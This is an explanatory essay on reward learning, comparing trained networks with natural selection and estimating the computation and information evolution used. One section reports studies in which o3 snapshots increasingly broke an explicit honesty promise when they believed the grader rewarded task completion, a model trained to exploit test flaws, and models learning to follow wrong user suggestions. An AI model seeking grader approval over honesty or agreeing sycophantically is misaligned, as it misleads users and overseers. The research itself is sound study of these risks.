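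None of this refutes the reward-is-enough hypothesis, which is about abilities. People did not need to want more descendants for selection to make them intelligent, which suggests that an optimisation process can produce great ability without producing a system that cares about the objective. But the human case does count against the common description of agents that learn from reward as reward maximisers. Such an agent may be very capable without maximising reward, just as people are intelligent without maximising fitness.

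Quintin Pope argued in 2023 that evolution tells us little about how trained networks will turn out. Selection acts on genomes, which set up a brain and some innate rewards but do not contain an adult's goals. Those goals develop through learning over the following decades. Selection could influence that learning only indirectly, by favouring some genomes over others after the learning had happened. Gradient descent, in contrast, can adjust the parameters that store a network's goals many thousands of times during training.

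Pope thinks training a network should be compared to learning within one lifetime, which makes the outcome look much less strange. People like ice cream because they have eaten it and found it rewarding. Our ancestors had no chance to learn to like it. The same innate rewards led to different tastes in a different environment, without anyone learning one goal and then switching to another.

Alex Turner argues in *Reward is not the optimization target* (2022) that in most reinforcement learning, reward strengthens whatever computations led to it. An agent rewarded for picking up litter may come to like picking up litter, and may never form the concept of reward. Turner agrees with Yudkowsky and Soares that training on an objective need not instil that objective. But he is more hopeful, because designers who understood which computations their rewards strengthen might be able to shape an agent's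 goals deliberately.

In 2023, Kaj Sotala objected that fitness measures how strongly selection favours a trait and was never the target of selection. Selection favoured particular traits, such as a taste for sweet food, sexual desire and attachment to children. People still have all of these, so there was no objective for them to abandon. His argument fits population geneticists' doubts about whether selection maximises anything. It also makes the example less alarming, but traits that helped in one environment may still have bad results in another.

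Pope's distinction between genomes and networks seems right, so we can't infer from the human case alone how likely such a mismatch is in a trained network. But gradient descent can still produce one. Researchers used it to train an agent to collect a coin that was always at the right-hand end of a video-game level, and the agent learned to run to the right instead. When they moved the coin, the agent often ran past it. Experiments on trained systems are therefore better evidence about this kind of mismatch than further argument about contraception.

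### Whether training makes language models seek reward

A language model in reinforcement learning gets its reward from a grader, an automated process that scores its answers. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) calls a model reward-seeking to the extent that it represents the grader and bases its behaviour on what it believes the grader rewards. This is hard to detect because, if the grader rewards honest work, a model that seeks the grader's reward will behave identically to one that aims to do honest work.

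Researchers at Apollo Research and OpenAI separated the two by changing what models believed. They trained two copies of the same model on invented documents that made opposite claims. In one set, the grader rewarded finishing the task while OpenAI's leadership preferred honesty. In the other set, these preferences were reversed. They then gave each copy a coding task that it could complete only by breaking an explicit promise to be honest. A model that doesn't care about the grader should not break its promise more often just because it believes the grader would approve.

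They applied this method to snapshots from a training run of OpenAI's o3 that included no safety training. An early snapshot broke its promise 40% of the time if it believed the grader rewarded task completion and 24% of the time if it believed the grader rewarded honesty. For a late snapshot, the figures were 87% and 9%, so the effect of the belief had grown from 16 percentage points to 78.

The late snapshot might simply have been more easily swayed by documents. To check this, the researchers used harmless programming style choices, such as single or double quotation marks, across 14 coding evaluations. As training went on, the models sided more with the grader against users or developers, but their choices changed little or not at all when the documents set two other parties against each other. This suggests that training had made the grader's preferences in particular more important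 to the model.

Deliberately training a model to cheat had a similar effect. A version of the open model gpt-oss-120b that had learned to exploit flaws in its tests shifted its behaviour towards the grader's supposed preference by an average of 86 percentage points, compared with 33 for the original.

The measure doesn't distinguish a model that values the grader's approval for its own sake from one that seeks approval as a means to something else, such as avoiding modification. The trend in o3 also varied between evaluations and may not be general. In *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?*, vigji (2026) tried to replicate the effect in Olmo 3, an open model with published snapshots from before and after reinforcement learning, and did not find it. This suggests that reinforcement learning need not make a model more reward-seeking, but it doesn't overturn the o3 result, because it was a course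 project on one model that differs from o3 in many ways.

Several groups have borrowed from population genetics to explain when such traits spread. Soubki, Tan and Cranmer (2026), in *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training*, derive the Price equation for reinforcement learning by treating a model's possible answers as a population. Let s be an answer's score for some trait, such as agreeing with the user, and let ω be the factor by which a training step changes that answer's probability. If an answer's score stays the same from one step to the next, the average level of the trait, T, changes by:

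ΔT = Cov(ω, s)

Suppose half of a model's answers agree with the user, and one training step makes each of these 10% more likely and each of the others 10% less likely. The covariance between agreement and the relative change in likelihood is 0.05, so agreement rises from 50% to 55%. The increase is the same whether the reward was for agreement or for something that happened to accompany agreement.

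They tested this on a small language model that answered multiple-choice arithmetic questions. Each question came with a suggested answer from a user, and the model was rewarded only for correct answers. When the suggestions in training were right at least half the time, the trained model followed almost every wrong suggestion in the test. Agreement with the user had spread because it was correlated with correct answers, much as a taste for sugar spread because it was correlated with nourishment. The result shows that this kind of mismatch can arise without a genome. It doesn't show that gradient descent and natural selection work in the same way, since the Price equation holds for any population.

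How common a trait is at the start also matters. According to *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), a behaviour's log-weight (the logarithm of its relative weight in the model's choices) increases at a rate proportional to its frequency times its average advantage in reward. A behaviour that appears in 1% of attempts therefore gains log-weight at first only a tenth as fast as one that appears in 10% of attempts and has the same average advantage. The report found that a behaviour's initial frequency and advantage together predicted its course through reinforcement learning better than initial frequency alone.

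Reward-seeking may be rare at first, but it is useful in every task that has a grader. *Physics of RL* uses a toy model to argue that more varied training therefore makes reward-seeking more likely to emerge. Suppose, ignoring the slow start, that a reward-seeking way of thinking begins with a thousandth of the weight of a habit that suits only one task, and that each success multiplies the weight of whatever the model used by 1.01. After 1,000 successes spread evenly over two tasks, each with its own habit, each habit has grown 145-fold. Reward-seeking, which could have helped every time, has grown about 21,000-fold but is still behind because it started so low. If the same 1,000 successes are spread evenly over ten tasks, each habit has grown only 2.7-fold and reward-seeking is well ahead.

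This hypothesis is about idealised learners and assumes that reward-seeking works equally well everywhere. Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026), by Teun van der Weij and colleagues, introduces a framework for measuring the training pressures that make a trait more or less common, and tests it on real training runs. The framework is meant to replace qualitative arguments about which traits will spread with quantities that researchers can compare.

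Even good measurements of these pressures may not be enough to predict what a model will pursue, because different motivations can earn the same reward. Redwood Research's *Fitness-Seekers* describes reward-seeking as one of a family of motivations that training would favour about equally, and says it is far from certain that any of them will arise. A model that sincerely wants to do what its developers intended could score just as well, as long as the grader rewards what they intended.

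## How much search evolution needed

Natural selection produced general intelligence over several hundred million years and an enormous number of animals. Whether it is feasible to repeat that search with a machine depends partly on how large the search was. Researchers have estimated its size in computation, by adding up the operations that animals' nervous systems performed, and in information, by working out how much a population can acquire from one generation of births and deaths.

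### The computation in animals' brains

The best-known estimate comes from a draft report that Ajeya Cotra, then at the funder Open Philanthropy, published in 2020. She wanted to forecast when someone could afford to train a "transformative" model, meaning one that changes the world at least as much as the Industrial Revolution did. Nobody knew how much computation that would take, so she used several biological quantities as rough guides, or anchors. The largest, the evolution anchor, assumes that engineers' methods are about as efficient as natural selection, so training would take about as much computation as all animals' brains have performed since neurons first evolved.

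The calculation in Ahuja and Schmidt's *Revisiting the Evolution Anchor in the Biological Anchors Report* multiplies three numbers. Its unit is the floating-point operation (FLOP), a single piece of arithmetic such as an addition or a multiplication.

| Factor | Estimate |
|---|---|
| Animals alive at a typical moment | 10²¹ |
| Operations per second in one animal's nervous system | 10⁴ |
| Seconds since the first neurons | 10¹⁶ |
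| Total operations | 10⁴¹ |

Cotra's typical animal is a nematode, a tiny worm. The best-studied species has 302 neurons and about 7,500 connections between them, so 10⁴ operations per second is roughly one per connection, or about 30 per neuron. Estimates of the number of nematodes alive today range from 10²⁰ to 10²². Neurons appeared between 600 million and a billion years ago, or 2 to 3 × 10¹⁶ seconds ago, which Cotra rounded to 10¹⁶.

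Counting large brains as well as worms hardly changes the total computation it took to produce people. If a human brain performs 10¹⁵ operations per second, the fewer than ten million people alive before agriculture would have added about a thousandth to the worms' total of 10²⁵ operations per second. Even seven billion people would perform about 7 × 10²⁴, slightly less than the worms.

Shulman and Bostrom had made a similar estimate in 2012, starting from insects. They assumed that each of the world's 10¹⁹ insects has as many neurons as a fruit fly, about 10⁵, and multiplied by ten to cover all other animals, for a total of 10²⁵ neurons. The computation needed to simulate a neuron depends on how much of its behaviour matters. A very simple model needs about 1,000 operations per second, and a model that reproduces the neuron's electrical behaviour needs 1.2 million. The most detailed models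 need up to 10,000 times more than that, while models that treat groups of neurons as units might need only one operation per neuron per second.

They then estimated that a computer would need to perform 10³¹ to 10⁴⁴ operations per second to re-run a billion years of evolution in one year. The upper figure follows from their inputs, but the lower one appears to be a mistake, because 10²⁵ neurons at one operation per second each, sped up a billion times, come to 10³⁴. A year has about 3 × 10⁷ seconds, so the corrected range for the whole computation is 3 × 10⁴¹ to 3 × 10⁵¹ operations. Cotra's figure is just below this range. The range is wide mostly because of uncertainty about how many operations each neuron requires, and very little because of uncertainty about how many animals there were.

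Today's largest training runs are far smaller. Epoch AI, a research institute that keeps a database of training runs, lists Grok 4's as the largest known, at about 5 × 10²⁶ operations. *Quanti calcoli servono per far funzionare l’intelligenza artificiale* (Bhatia, 2026) gives a higher figure for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, nearly 10²⁷. Cotra's estimate for evolution is 200 trillion times the first figure and about 100 trillion times the second. Many leading models use less. According to *backslashN's Shortform* (backslashN, 2026), Anthropic has said that most of the Claude models it released in 2026 took no more than 10²⁶ operations, including reinforcement learning.

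Epoch AI estimates that one data centre, which Amazon built for Anthropic, has the computing power of 700,000 Nvidia H100 chips. Each chip can perform about 10¹⁵ operations per second, so the whole site would need more than four trillion years to perform 10⁴¹. The computation used in the largest language-model training runs has grown about fivefold a year since 2020. At that pace, training runs would take another twenty years to reach 10⁴¹ operations.

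Cotra expected engineers to need fewer than 10⁴¹ operations. Training AlphaStar, a DeepMind program that reached a very high standard at the strategy game StarCraft, took about as much computation as animals' brains, at 10²⁵ operations per second, performed in a hundredth of a second. If engineers' methods were no better than natural selection, AlphaStar should have been about as capable as the first animals with neurons, which probably resembled tiny jellyfish. She therefore treated the evolution anchor as a soft upper bound, and thought it about 90% likely that this much computation or less would be enough even with the algorithms of 2020.

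On the same scale, GPT-6 Astra's training corresponds to less than two minutes of evolution. It used about as much computation as a thousand human brains do in their first 32 years, if each brain performs 10¹⁵ operations per second and so 10²⁴ in total. Evolution's outer loop therefore used about 10¹⁷ times as much computation as one run of its inner loop, which is one person's learning over those 32 years.

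These comparisons show that engineers can produce impressive abilities with far less search than evolution needed. But AlphaStar began by imitating human players, and language models begin by predicting human text, so both started from the products of brains that natural selection had already built. The comparisons are therefore much weaker evidence about how much search an agent would need if it started with only a reward.

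### The cost of a world to evolve in

Cotra's total covers the animals' brains but not their surroundings, which already existed in natural evolution. Sempere (2022) objected in *A concern about the “evolutionary anchor” of Ajeya Cotra’s report* that anyone re-running evolution on a computer would have to simulate the surroundings too. He thought that omitting them could put the estimate off by many orders of magnitude, which would make the anchor much less useful as an upper bound.

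Sempere offered some existing simulations as reference points. The recommended hardware for the video game Minecraft can perform about 5 × 10¹¹ operations per second, and a supercomputer simulation of the Earth's atmosphere used hardware capable of about 4 × 10¹³. Ahuja and Schmidt calculated that running each for a billion years would take 5 × 10²⁷ and 4 × 10²⁹ operations respectively, which are negligible compared with 10⁴¹.

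This greatly understates the computation needed, because one copy of Minecraft could not hold 10²¹ worms. If a copy can hold a thousand animals, simulating each animal's share of the world takes 5 × 10⁸ operations per second, 50,000 times as many as simulating its nervous system. The total then rises from 10⁴¹ to about 5 × 10⁴⁵ operations.

The pseudonymous blogger Meandering Moose gave a far higher estimate, based on simulating every atom. The blogger assumed 10²⁸ atoms in each of 10¹⁰ people, multiplied by a million to include other living things and their surroundings, and allowed one operation per atom per second, for a total of 10⁶⁰. Ahuja and Schmidt think even this is too low for a real molecular simulation, because atoms affect one another and the computation needed grows faster than the number of atoms.

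But intelligence probably does not depend on simulating every atom correctly. Shulman and Bostrom argue that the best environment for evolving intelligence is probably quite unlike nature. For example, engineers could build one that favours abstract reasoning over fast reflexes, and could test a creature's competence without simulating its whole life. Ahuja and Schmidt tried to work out how simple a world could be and still let intelligence evolve, but gave up after about fifteen hours. They also noticed that an answer would defeat the purpose of the anchor, because it would replace an estimate of what evolution did with a guess about what it could have done.

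Ege Erdil started from the Earth's energy budget, about 4 × 10²⁴ joules a year, rather than counting brains or worlds. Physics sets a minimum energy for erasing one bit, so at a temperature near that of empty space this budget would allow at most 10⁴⁷ erasures a year. Erdil reduced the figure because a single operation takes hundreds of erasures, real systems use far more than the minimum energy, most sunlight contributes nothing to evolution, and the Earth is much warmer than space. This left about 10³⁶ operations a year, or 10⁴⁵ in a billion years.

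Ahuja and Schmidt preferred to convert energy into operations at the rate of the human body or brain, and got 2 × 10⁴⁰ or 6 × 10⁴⁰, a little below Cotra's figure. The agreement is less reassuring than it looks because the answer depends heavily on the share of the Earth's energy assumed to have gone into computing, which nobody has measured. At the efficiency of a brain that performs 10¹⁵ operations per second on about 20 watts, the Earth's entire energy budget over a billion years would yield roughly 10⁴⁷ operations. An energy budget also limits only what happened on Earth, and a computer may need more energy to simulate a process than the process itself used.

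Two further corrections could raise the estimate. Jennifer Lin pointed out that evolution searched a much larger space of brain designs than the space of network designs engineers had explored by 2020, and that nobody knows how to describe the larger space. Erdil also concluded that allowing for the possibility that humans may have evolved through unusual luck would add at most six orders of magnitude.

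### What engineers could leave out

Natural selection was not directed at intelligence, and much of what it did was irrelevant to producing it. Shulman and Bostrom give the example of cell chemistry. Much of evolution may have gone into developing the molecules that supply cells with energy, but engineers can run computers on mains electricity. Even among animals with brains, much of the selection was for other traits, such as immune defences against evolving parasites.

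Even where intelligence helped, its disadvantages often outweighed the benefit. A larger brain needs more food and takes longer to mature, and in a very dangerous place an animal may die before it can use what it has learned. Evolution also keeps producing mutations that have always been lethal. It can get stuck with a design that no small change improves. An engineer could make a larger change or set a graded series of intelligence tests. Cotra added that the number of animals alive depended on how much food there was, so it was probably far larger than an efficient search would need.

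Shulman and Bostrom could not say how much computation all this would save, and wrote that it might be 5, 10 or 25 orders of magnitude. A saving of 5 would leave the task far out of reach on any of these estimates. A saving of 25 would reduce Cotra's total to 10¹⁶ operations, which one modern chip could perform in about ten seconds. This range is too wide to determine from the count of evolution's operations whether artificial evolution is feasible.

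The computation saved by using gradients is easier to estimate. Evolution strategies can need about as many perturbed copies of a network as it has parameters to estimate a gradient well. Backpropagation, the usual way to compute gradients, takes roughly three times the computation of running the network once. For a network with a billion parameters, it could reduce the computation at each step by more than eight orders of magnitude. The saving is smaller when only a few directions in parameter space affect the score.

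Backpropagation needs an error that varies smoothly with the network's output, such as the error in predicting the next word. An agent rewarded for collecting pebbles on a beach has no such error. It can use gradients to adjust its network, but it still has to find out by trial and error which actions lead to more pebbles. So a reward learner gets only part of this saving, while a learner that predicts text gets nearly all of it.

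### Whether the anchor applies to engineered systems

In 2021 Eliezer Yudkowsky attacked the approach in an essay subtitled "The Trick That Never Works". He accepted that the human brain shows the problem can be solved, and that someone will therefore probably solve it eventually. But he thought people can almost never predict a new technology's arrival more than a couple of years ahead, and he saw no link between the path of evolution and that of human research. As Ahuja and Schmidt summarise his argument, progress depends on new ideas, such as the transformer, the network design behind today's language models. Running ELIZA, a 1960s chatbot, on a bigger computer could not have turned it into GPT-3.

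Carl Shulman and others reply that researchers tend to find good algorithms soon after they get the hardware that makes them worth trying. If so, growth in computing power can still be a guide to progress. This supports forecasts based on computing power in general, but it doesn't show how to convert operations in a worm into operations in a data centre. Without that conversion, 10⁴¹ is only the amount of computation needed for a search that no engineer would carry out in the same way.

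In *What Happened With Bio Anchors?*, Alexander (2026) compares Cotra's forecast with what has happened since. Cotra's headline prediction of the 2050s now looks too late. She was nearly right about how fast spending would grow and chip prices would fall. Her main error was expecting algorithms to become about 30% more efficient each year, when the actual improvement was about 200%. She had relied largely on one study of image recognition for this estimate, and had warned that she spent less time on it than on any other main part of the forecast.

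The error compounds quickly. Over six years, algorithms improving by 30% a year become about five times as efficient, while those improving by 200% a year become more than 700 times as efficient. Cotra's anchors assume 2020 algorithms, so if the 200% rate applied to the evolution anchor, it would have fallen from 10⁴¹ FLOP to about 10³⁸ by 2026.

Alexander thinks the break with existing methods that Yudkowsky expected has not happened, and that most of the improvement has come from more computation and steadily better algorithms. He also found that the evolution anchor made little difference to the forecast, because Cotra gave it a weight of only 10% and the highest and lowest anchors roughly cancelled out. (Alexander gives the anchor as 10⁴⁵, but Cotra's report has 10⁴¹.) Marius Hobbhahn had suggested reducing its weight to 3%, because evolutionary algorithms are so inefficient.

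### How much a generation can teach

Counting operations measures the total search effort, most of which may have been wasted, whereas counting bits measures how much information a lineage could have gained from selection, regardless of the effort involved.

Suppose an animal has *k* offspring, all genetically different, and only one survives to breed. It takes log₂(*k*) bits to specify one of *k* equally likely possibilities, so the choice of survivor passes on at most log₂(*k*) bits. The limit is 1 bit for two offspring, 3 bits for eight and about 10 bits for a thousand. An oak that drops a million acorns for each one that becomes a mature tree gets no more than 20 bits. Selection reaches the limit only when genes alone decide which offspring survives. If a storm kills all but one at random, the survivor's genes carry no new information about what works.

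In 1961 Motoo Kimura used similar reasoning to estimate how much genetic information animals had gained. When a variant with an initial share *p* takes over a population, the gain is log₂(1/*p*) bits, or about 10 bits for a variant that starts in one animal in a thousand. For the variant to take over, animals without it must die early or leave fewer offspring, and a species can withstand only so much of this in each generation. From this limit, Kimura estimated a gain of about 0.29 bits per generation. At one generation a year, that is roughly 10⁸ bits, or about 12 megabytes, over the 500 million years since the Cambrian period.

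Sexual reproduction may allow much faster gains. Shulman and Bostrom cite a model by the physicist David MacKay in which every site in the genome has a good and a bad setting, and fitness is the number of sites in the good setting. In an asexual population, two helpful mutations that arise in different animals can't combine in one descendant. One lineage eventually replaces the other, whose mutation disappears. If the fitter half of each generation survives, the population gains at most about one good site per generation.

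With sex, a descendant can inherit good mutations that arose in two different animals. Suppose a genome has 10⁸ sites and each is equally likely to be good or bad. The number of good sites then varies between animals with a standard deviation of half the square root of 10⁸, which is 5,000. The upper half of a bell curve averages about 0.8 standard deviations above the mean, so if the fitter half survive, the average rises by about 4,000 good sites in one generation. Sex then reshuffles the sites, which restores much of the variation.

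This is consistent with the limit of log₂(*k*) bits, which applies to each choice of survivor. In a large population, many such choices happen in every generation, and sex combines their results in later animals. But the model's assumptions favor sex, since each site helps or harms independently of the others, and real genes often interact. Kimura's 10⁸ bits is therefore a rough figure for one set of assumptions, and the true number could be well above or below it.

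Cotra's estimate and Kimura's figure together imply that evolution performed about 10³³ operations for every bit that an animal lineage gained. *The Extreme Inefficiency of RL for Frontier Models* (Ord, 2025) puts GPT-4 at about 10¹² parameters, which can store roughly 3 × 10¹³ bits. Bhatia estimates that its training took 2.1 × 10²⁵ operations, or about 10¹² for each bit of storage. This comparison is biased in GPT-4's favor, because a network need not fill its capacity with anything useful and because evolution's operations served millions of species at once. Even after a billionfold correction for both effects together, GPT-4's training used about a trillionth as many operations per bit as evolution did.

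### How much a reward can teach

One can measure a reward in the same way. If an agent succeeds at a task with probability *p* and learns only whether it passed or failed, the result carries an average of

H(p) = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p)

bits. The average is highest when success and failure are equally likely.

| Chance of success | Bits per attempt | Attempts per bit |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1 | 1 |
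| 10% | 0.47 | 2 |
| 1% | 0.08 | 12 |
| 0.1% | 0.01 | 88 |

A pass/fail reward carries at most one bit of information, as much as keeping one offspring out of two. An agent gets that information after one attempt, while selection takes a generation. But the reward carries very little information when the agent nearly always fails. With a one-in-a-trillion chance of success, an agent would need about 24 billion attempts to get one bit.

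Natural selection largely avoids this problem because it depends on relative fitness, and some squirrels leave more offspring than others even if all of them are clumsy. AlphaZero had the same advantage because it played against itself. Apart from draws, each side had an even chance of winning, so each result provided close to 1 bit of information. An agent that has to meet a fixed standard, such as solving a hard problem, doesn't have this advantage.

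In 2025 several researchers applied this reasoning to language models. In *LoRA Without Regret*, John Schulman and colleagues at Thinking Machines studied a way of fine-tuning a model by training a small add-on while leaving the original parameters unchanged. They found that in reinforcement learning, even the smallest add-on could do as well as adjusting the whole model. Hugging Face's *TRL documentation* attributes this to policy-gradient methods extracting only about 1 bit per episode, which leaves little for the add-on to store. For example, 32 attempts at each of 10,000 mathematics problems supply at most 320,000 bits. The smallest add-on for a model with 8 billion parameters has about 3 million parameters, more than enough to store that much information.

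Ord contrasts this with pretraining, in which a model can learn from every token (a word or part of a word). GPT-4 had about 3 bits of storage for each token of its training data, and at that rate 10,000 tokens of pretraining could supply about 30,000 bits. A model that writes 10,000 tokens before it gets a pass or a fail learns at most 1 bit from them. The gap widens as tasks get longer, because the model writes more tokens for each pass or fail.

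Part of the gap comes from what each kind of training reveals after a wrong answer. Suppose a model gives the right answer a probability of 1%. A training example that contains the answer provides log₂(100), or about 6.6 bits. If the model guesses and learns only whether it was right, it gets 0.08 bits on average, about one-eightieth as much. With only two possible answers the difference disappears, since finding out that one is wrong reveals the other. The difference is large for open-ended tasks because they have enormous numbers of possible answers.

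Reward learning could still be feasible despite these figures. If a reward had to supply 10⁸ bits, Kimura's estimate for 500 million years of animal evolution, an agent that succeeded half the time could get them from 100 million episodes. With 10,000 tokens per episode and 10¹² operations per token, this would take 10²⁴ operations, a thousandth of what GPT-6 Astra's training took. At a success rate of 1%, it would take about twelve times as many. These are minimum estimates, because they assume that the agent wastes none of the information and that its tasks are always at the right level of difficulty. They also assume that an agent needs no more bits than a genome, even though the agent has no body or womb to turn those bits into a brain.

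### What an agent learns besides its reward

An agent also sees what happens after it acts and, as Silver and colleagues pointed out, can learn to predict its observations. If an episode lasts 1,000 steps and each observation contains 100 bits that the agent could not have predicted, the agent gets 100,000 bits from its observations and at most 1 from a pass/fail reward. The limit of about 1 bit per episode applies to simple policy-gradient methods, which learn only from the reward, but an agent that also learns a model of its world can take in far more.

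Value estimates add no information to the agent's experience, but they let it use the result of one episode to judge a position it reaches in another. *Reinforcement Learning, Bit by Bit* (Lu et al.) treats designing such agents as deciding what information to seek, how to seek it and what to keep. An agent that chooses its experiences well could need far fewer than one that waits for rewards to arrive.

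Designers can also make the reward richer by scoring each step of a solution, or even each token. Thinking Machines reported that scoring every token made training 50 to 100 times faster than giving a single reward at the end. However, the scores came from a stronger model, so this method passes on what another model has already learned and can't show how the first capable model would arise from reward.

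The number of bits also does not measure how useful they are. Reinforcement learning made OpenAI's o3 much better at reasoning than earlier models, although by Ord's reasoning it supplied only a tiny fraction of the information in o3's parameters. A single bit can be very useful if a model already has two ways of solving a problem and the bit indicates which one works. This fits Gan and Isola's evidence that much of the success of reward-based training comes from pretraining.

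Natural selection has no equivalent of these observations, since nothing a squirrel sees enters its genes. An agent that learns during its lifetime can therefore gain information much faster than evolution did, even if its reward is just as sparse. It still needs the reward to learn what to use that information for. For example, it could learn how tides move pebbles by watching the sea, but it would need the reward to learn that pebbles are worth collecting.

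## What animals inherit, and how much experience a learner needs

A colt can walk within hours of birth, before it has had much time to learn from rewards. Many people therefore object that animals are poor evidence for reward learning. They argue that animals learn quickly because they inherit, through natural selection, much of what they would otherwise have to learn. If so, we can't tell from the length of an animal's life how much experience a learner would need if it started with only a reward.

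### Behaviour that needs little or no learning

In *A critique of pure learning and what artificial neural networks can learn*, the neuroscientist Zador (2019) argued that most animal behaviour comes from the genome and not from clever learning algorithms. Spiders can hunt from birth, rats avoid the smell of fox urine, and mice react defensively to a looming shape, which could be a bird of prey. *Complex computation from developmental priors* adds the example of turtles, which head for the sea after hatching.

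At least one complicated behaviour, burrow digging in deer mice, is probably inherited rather than learned quickly or copied from parents. Closely related species of deer mice dig burrows that differ greatly in length and complexity. In an experiment, pups reared by foster mothers of another species still dug burrows like those of their biological parents.

Zador also noted that one system for answering questions about images had trained on more than ten million labelled examples. A child who asked a question every second, day and night, would need nearly four months to collect that many. Children must therefore learn to recognise objects in some other way, and many researchers suspect that the brain has a powerful algorithm for learning without labels. Zador accepts that such an algorithm may exist but doubts that even the best one could explain how a colt walks so soon after birth.

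Natural selection tends to favour innate ability because it helps animals survive while they are young. Suppose two species are alike except that one performs at 98% of its adult level at birth, while the other starts at 50% and needs a month to catch up. More of the first species will survive the month. As with the lever-pullers, learning is still worthwhile when important facts, such as the location of local fruit trees, differ from one life to the next.

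Midler and Vazquez (2026) write that evolution gives the brain both innate reflexes and a greater potential to learn. For example, monkeys raised without seeing any faces prefer faces the first time they see them, but they still have to learn to recognise individuals.

Silver and colleagues concede part of the objection when they point out that a newborn gazelle may have to run from a lion before it has had any chance to learn to do so. So reward can't explain what an animal knows at birth, even if it is enough to explain everything the animal learns later.

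A gazelle needs innate knowledge largely because it has only one life. A simulated gazelle can start again each time a predator kills it, so an artificial agent could learn by trial and error what a real gazelle must know at birth. A machine that can practise safely therefore does not strictly need innate reflexes, but it needs more experience to learn without them.

### How much a genome can hold

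The human genome has about 3 billion base pairs. Each is one of four possibilities, which takes 2 bits to specify, so the genome can hold at most 6 billion bits, or 750 megabytes. *Lost in translation* compares this to the capacity of an old compact disc.

The human brain has about 10¹⁴ synapses, the connections between neurons. Even at one bit per synapse, describing them would take almost 17,000 times as much information as the genome can hold. Zador's estimate is higher because he counts the information needed to specify where each connection goes. Picking one target among 10¹¹ neurons takes log₂(10¹¹), or about 37 bits, so all the connections take 3.7 × 10¹⁵ bits. That is about 600,000 times the capacity of the genome, which also has to encode the rest of the body.

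The worm *C. elegans* has 302 neurons, so a table of all possible connections between them has 302², or about 91,000, entries. Its genome can hold about 2 × 10⁸ bits, enough to store that table about 2,000 times at one bit per entry. The wiring is in fact largely the same in every worm of an inbred strain.

A mammal's genome must contain rules for growing a brain. The rule "connect each neuron to its four nearest neighbours" can wire a grid of any size, but the resulting network is simple. Zador also gives the more powerful example of an instruction to find the network that plays Go as well as possible, given the rules of the game. This short instruction specifies a very capable network, but following it takes an enormous number of games. A genome can save space in the same way by leaving details to be learned, but the animal then has to spend part of its life learning them.

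This calculation rules out the idea that evolution stored an adult's connection strengths in the genome, but animals could still inherit a lot of knowledge. The genome's 750 megabytes could store a neural network with 375 million 16-bit parameters. The useful content may be much smaller. Only 1–2% of the genome codes for proteins (though some of the rest controls when genes are active), and Kimura roughly estimated that selection has added 12 megabytes since the Cambrian. But even 12 megabytes could hold many reflexes, wiring rules and built-in rewards.

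Zador suspects that the genome's small size may even be an advantage, because it favours general rules that work in many situations. He points out that the human genome could have been much larger, since a lungfish's is more than 40 times as large.

### Putting a network through a bottleneck

In *Encoding innate ability through a genomic bottleneck*, Shuvaev, Lachi and colleagues (2024) tested how much ability a small artificial genome can carry. They used a large neural network to perform a task and a much smaller one as its genome. Each neuron in the large network has a short binary label. Given the labels of any two neurons, the small network calculates the strength of the connection between those neurons.

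The researchers trained the large network briefly on its task. They then trained the small network to reproduce the large network's connection strengths, and used its approximations as the starting point for another round. For handwritten digits, they repeated this 500 times. The table shows how well the large network then performed without further training. Random guessing would score 10% on both tasks.

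| Task | Parameters in the large network | Compression | Score at "birth" | Score of an ordinary trained network |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits | 636,010 | 322-fold | 94% | 98% |
| Handwritten digits | 636,010 | 1,038-fold | 79% | 98% |
| Photographs in ten categories | 1.4 million | 92-fold | 76% | 89% |

The method also worked for agents trained by reward. In the video game BeamRider, a network with 3.3 million parameters kept nearly all of its ability after 492-fold compression, and still did very well at about 3,500-fold. Another task rewarded a simulated cheetah for running fast. Ordinary agents often learned to tumble on their heads or slide on their backs, but those that started from a compressed network ran normally. When gravity increased by half, these agents also adapted faster than agents that started with a full copy of an ordinary trained network.

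But innate ability did not make the networks learn faster. On the photographs, a compressed network started with a higher score, then improved along the same path as a network that had reached that score by training. Starting with a network compressed for digits slightly slowed learning to recognise clothing. The photograph network did help with house numbers, cutting training from about 20 passes through the data to one. An uncompressed copy helped just as much but contained 92 times as many numbers.

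These results make it plausible that a genome can encode a lot of ability. But a human brain would need at least 17,000-fold compression, even if the whole genome described the brain. The networks were also much larger than their tasks required, which makes compression easier. Shuvaev and colleagues note that researchers can often remove 90% of a network's parameters with little loss of accuracy.

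We learn less from the experiments about how natural selection could find such a genome. Shuvaev and colleagues used gradient descent for both networks and fed what the large network had learned back into its genome in every round. Animals can't pass on what they learn this way, so selection had to find good wiring rules without that feedback.

### Removing and supplying priors

In *Investigating Human Priors for Playing Video Games* (2018), Dubey, Agrawal and colleagues measured how much people rely on what they already know. Players had to take a key to a door while avoiding spikes and enemies, and nobody told them the goal. The researchers made versions of the game with graphics that hid particular clues, but kept the layout and the shortest solution the same. In one version, plain coloured blocks replaced the key, the door and the other objects. A different group of 120 people played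 each version.

| What the researchers changed | Average minutes | Average deaths | Different game states visited |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 1.8 | 3.3 | 3,011 |
| Ladders needed an unusual sequence of keys | 3.6 | 6 | 5,942 |
| Objects became plain blocks | 4.3 | 11.1 | 7,205 |
| Players couldn't see what they could stand on or climb | 4.7 | 10.7 | 7,031 |
| Objects had misleading appearances | 6.1 | 13.7 | 9,400 |
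| As in the fourth row, and no two platforms or ladders looked alike | 7.6 | 14.8 | 11,715 |
| Decoy blocks hid where the objects were | 7.7 | 20.2 | 12,232 |
| All visual clues about objects hidden | 20 | 40 | About 27,000 |

In the last version, players moved around almost at random, and many said they could finish only by memorising the game. So many people gave up that the researchers had to raise the pay.

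The full game was too hard for the reinforcement learners of the time, so the researchers tested one on a smaller game. The learner took about 4 million actions to finish, whether or not the graphics gave useful clues. People took about 3,000 actions with the clues and 6,500 without them. The learner thus needed about 1,300 times as many actions as people with the clues and about 600 times as many without them, a change due mostly to people getting worse. But the learner took nearly twice as long when similarities between objects were hidden. The researchers think this is because its convolutional network, a design that looks for the same patterns everywhere in an image, is built on the assumption that similar things behave alike.

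Priors explain much of the human advantage here, but perhaps not all of it. People needed 20 minutes for the hardest version, or about 60,000 actions at roughly 3,000 a minute, which is far fewer than the learner needed for an easier game. Those players still knew that things fall and which keys move left and right. When the researchers also reversed gravity and scrambled the keys, even they found the game extremely hard, despite having played an earlier version hundreds of times.

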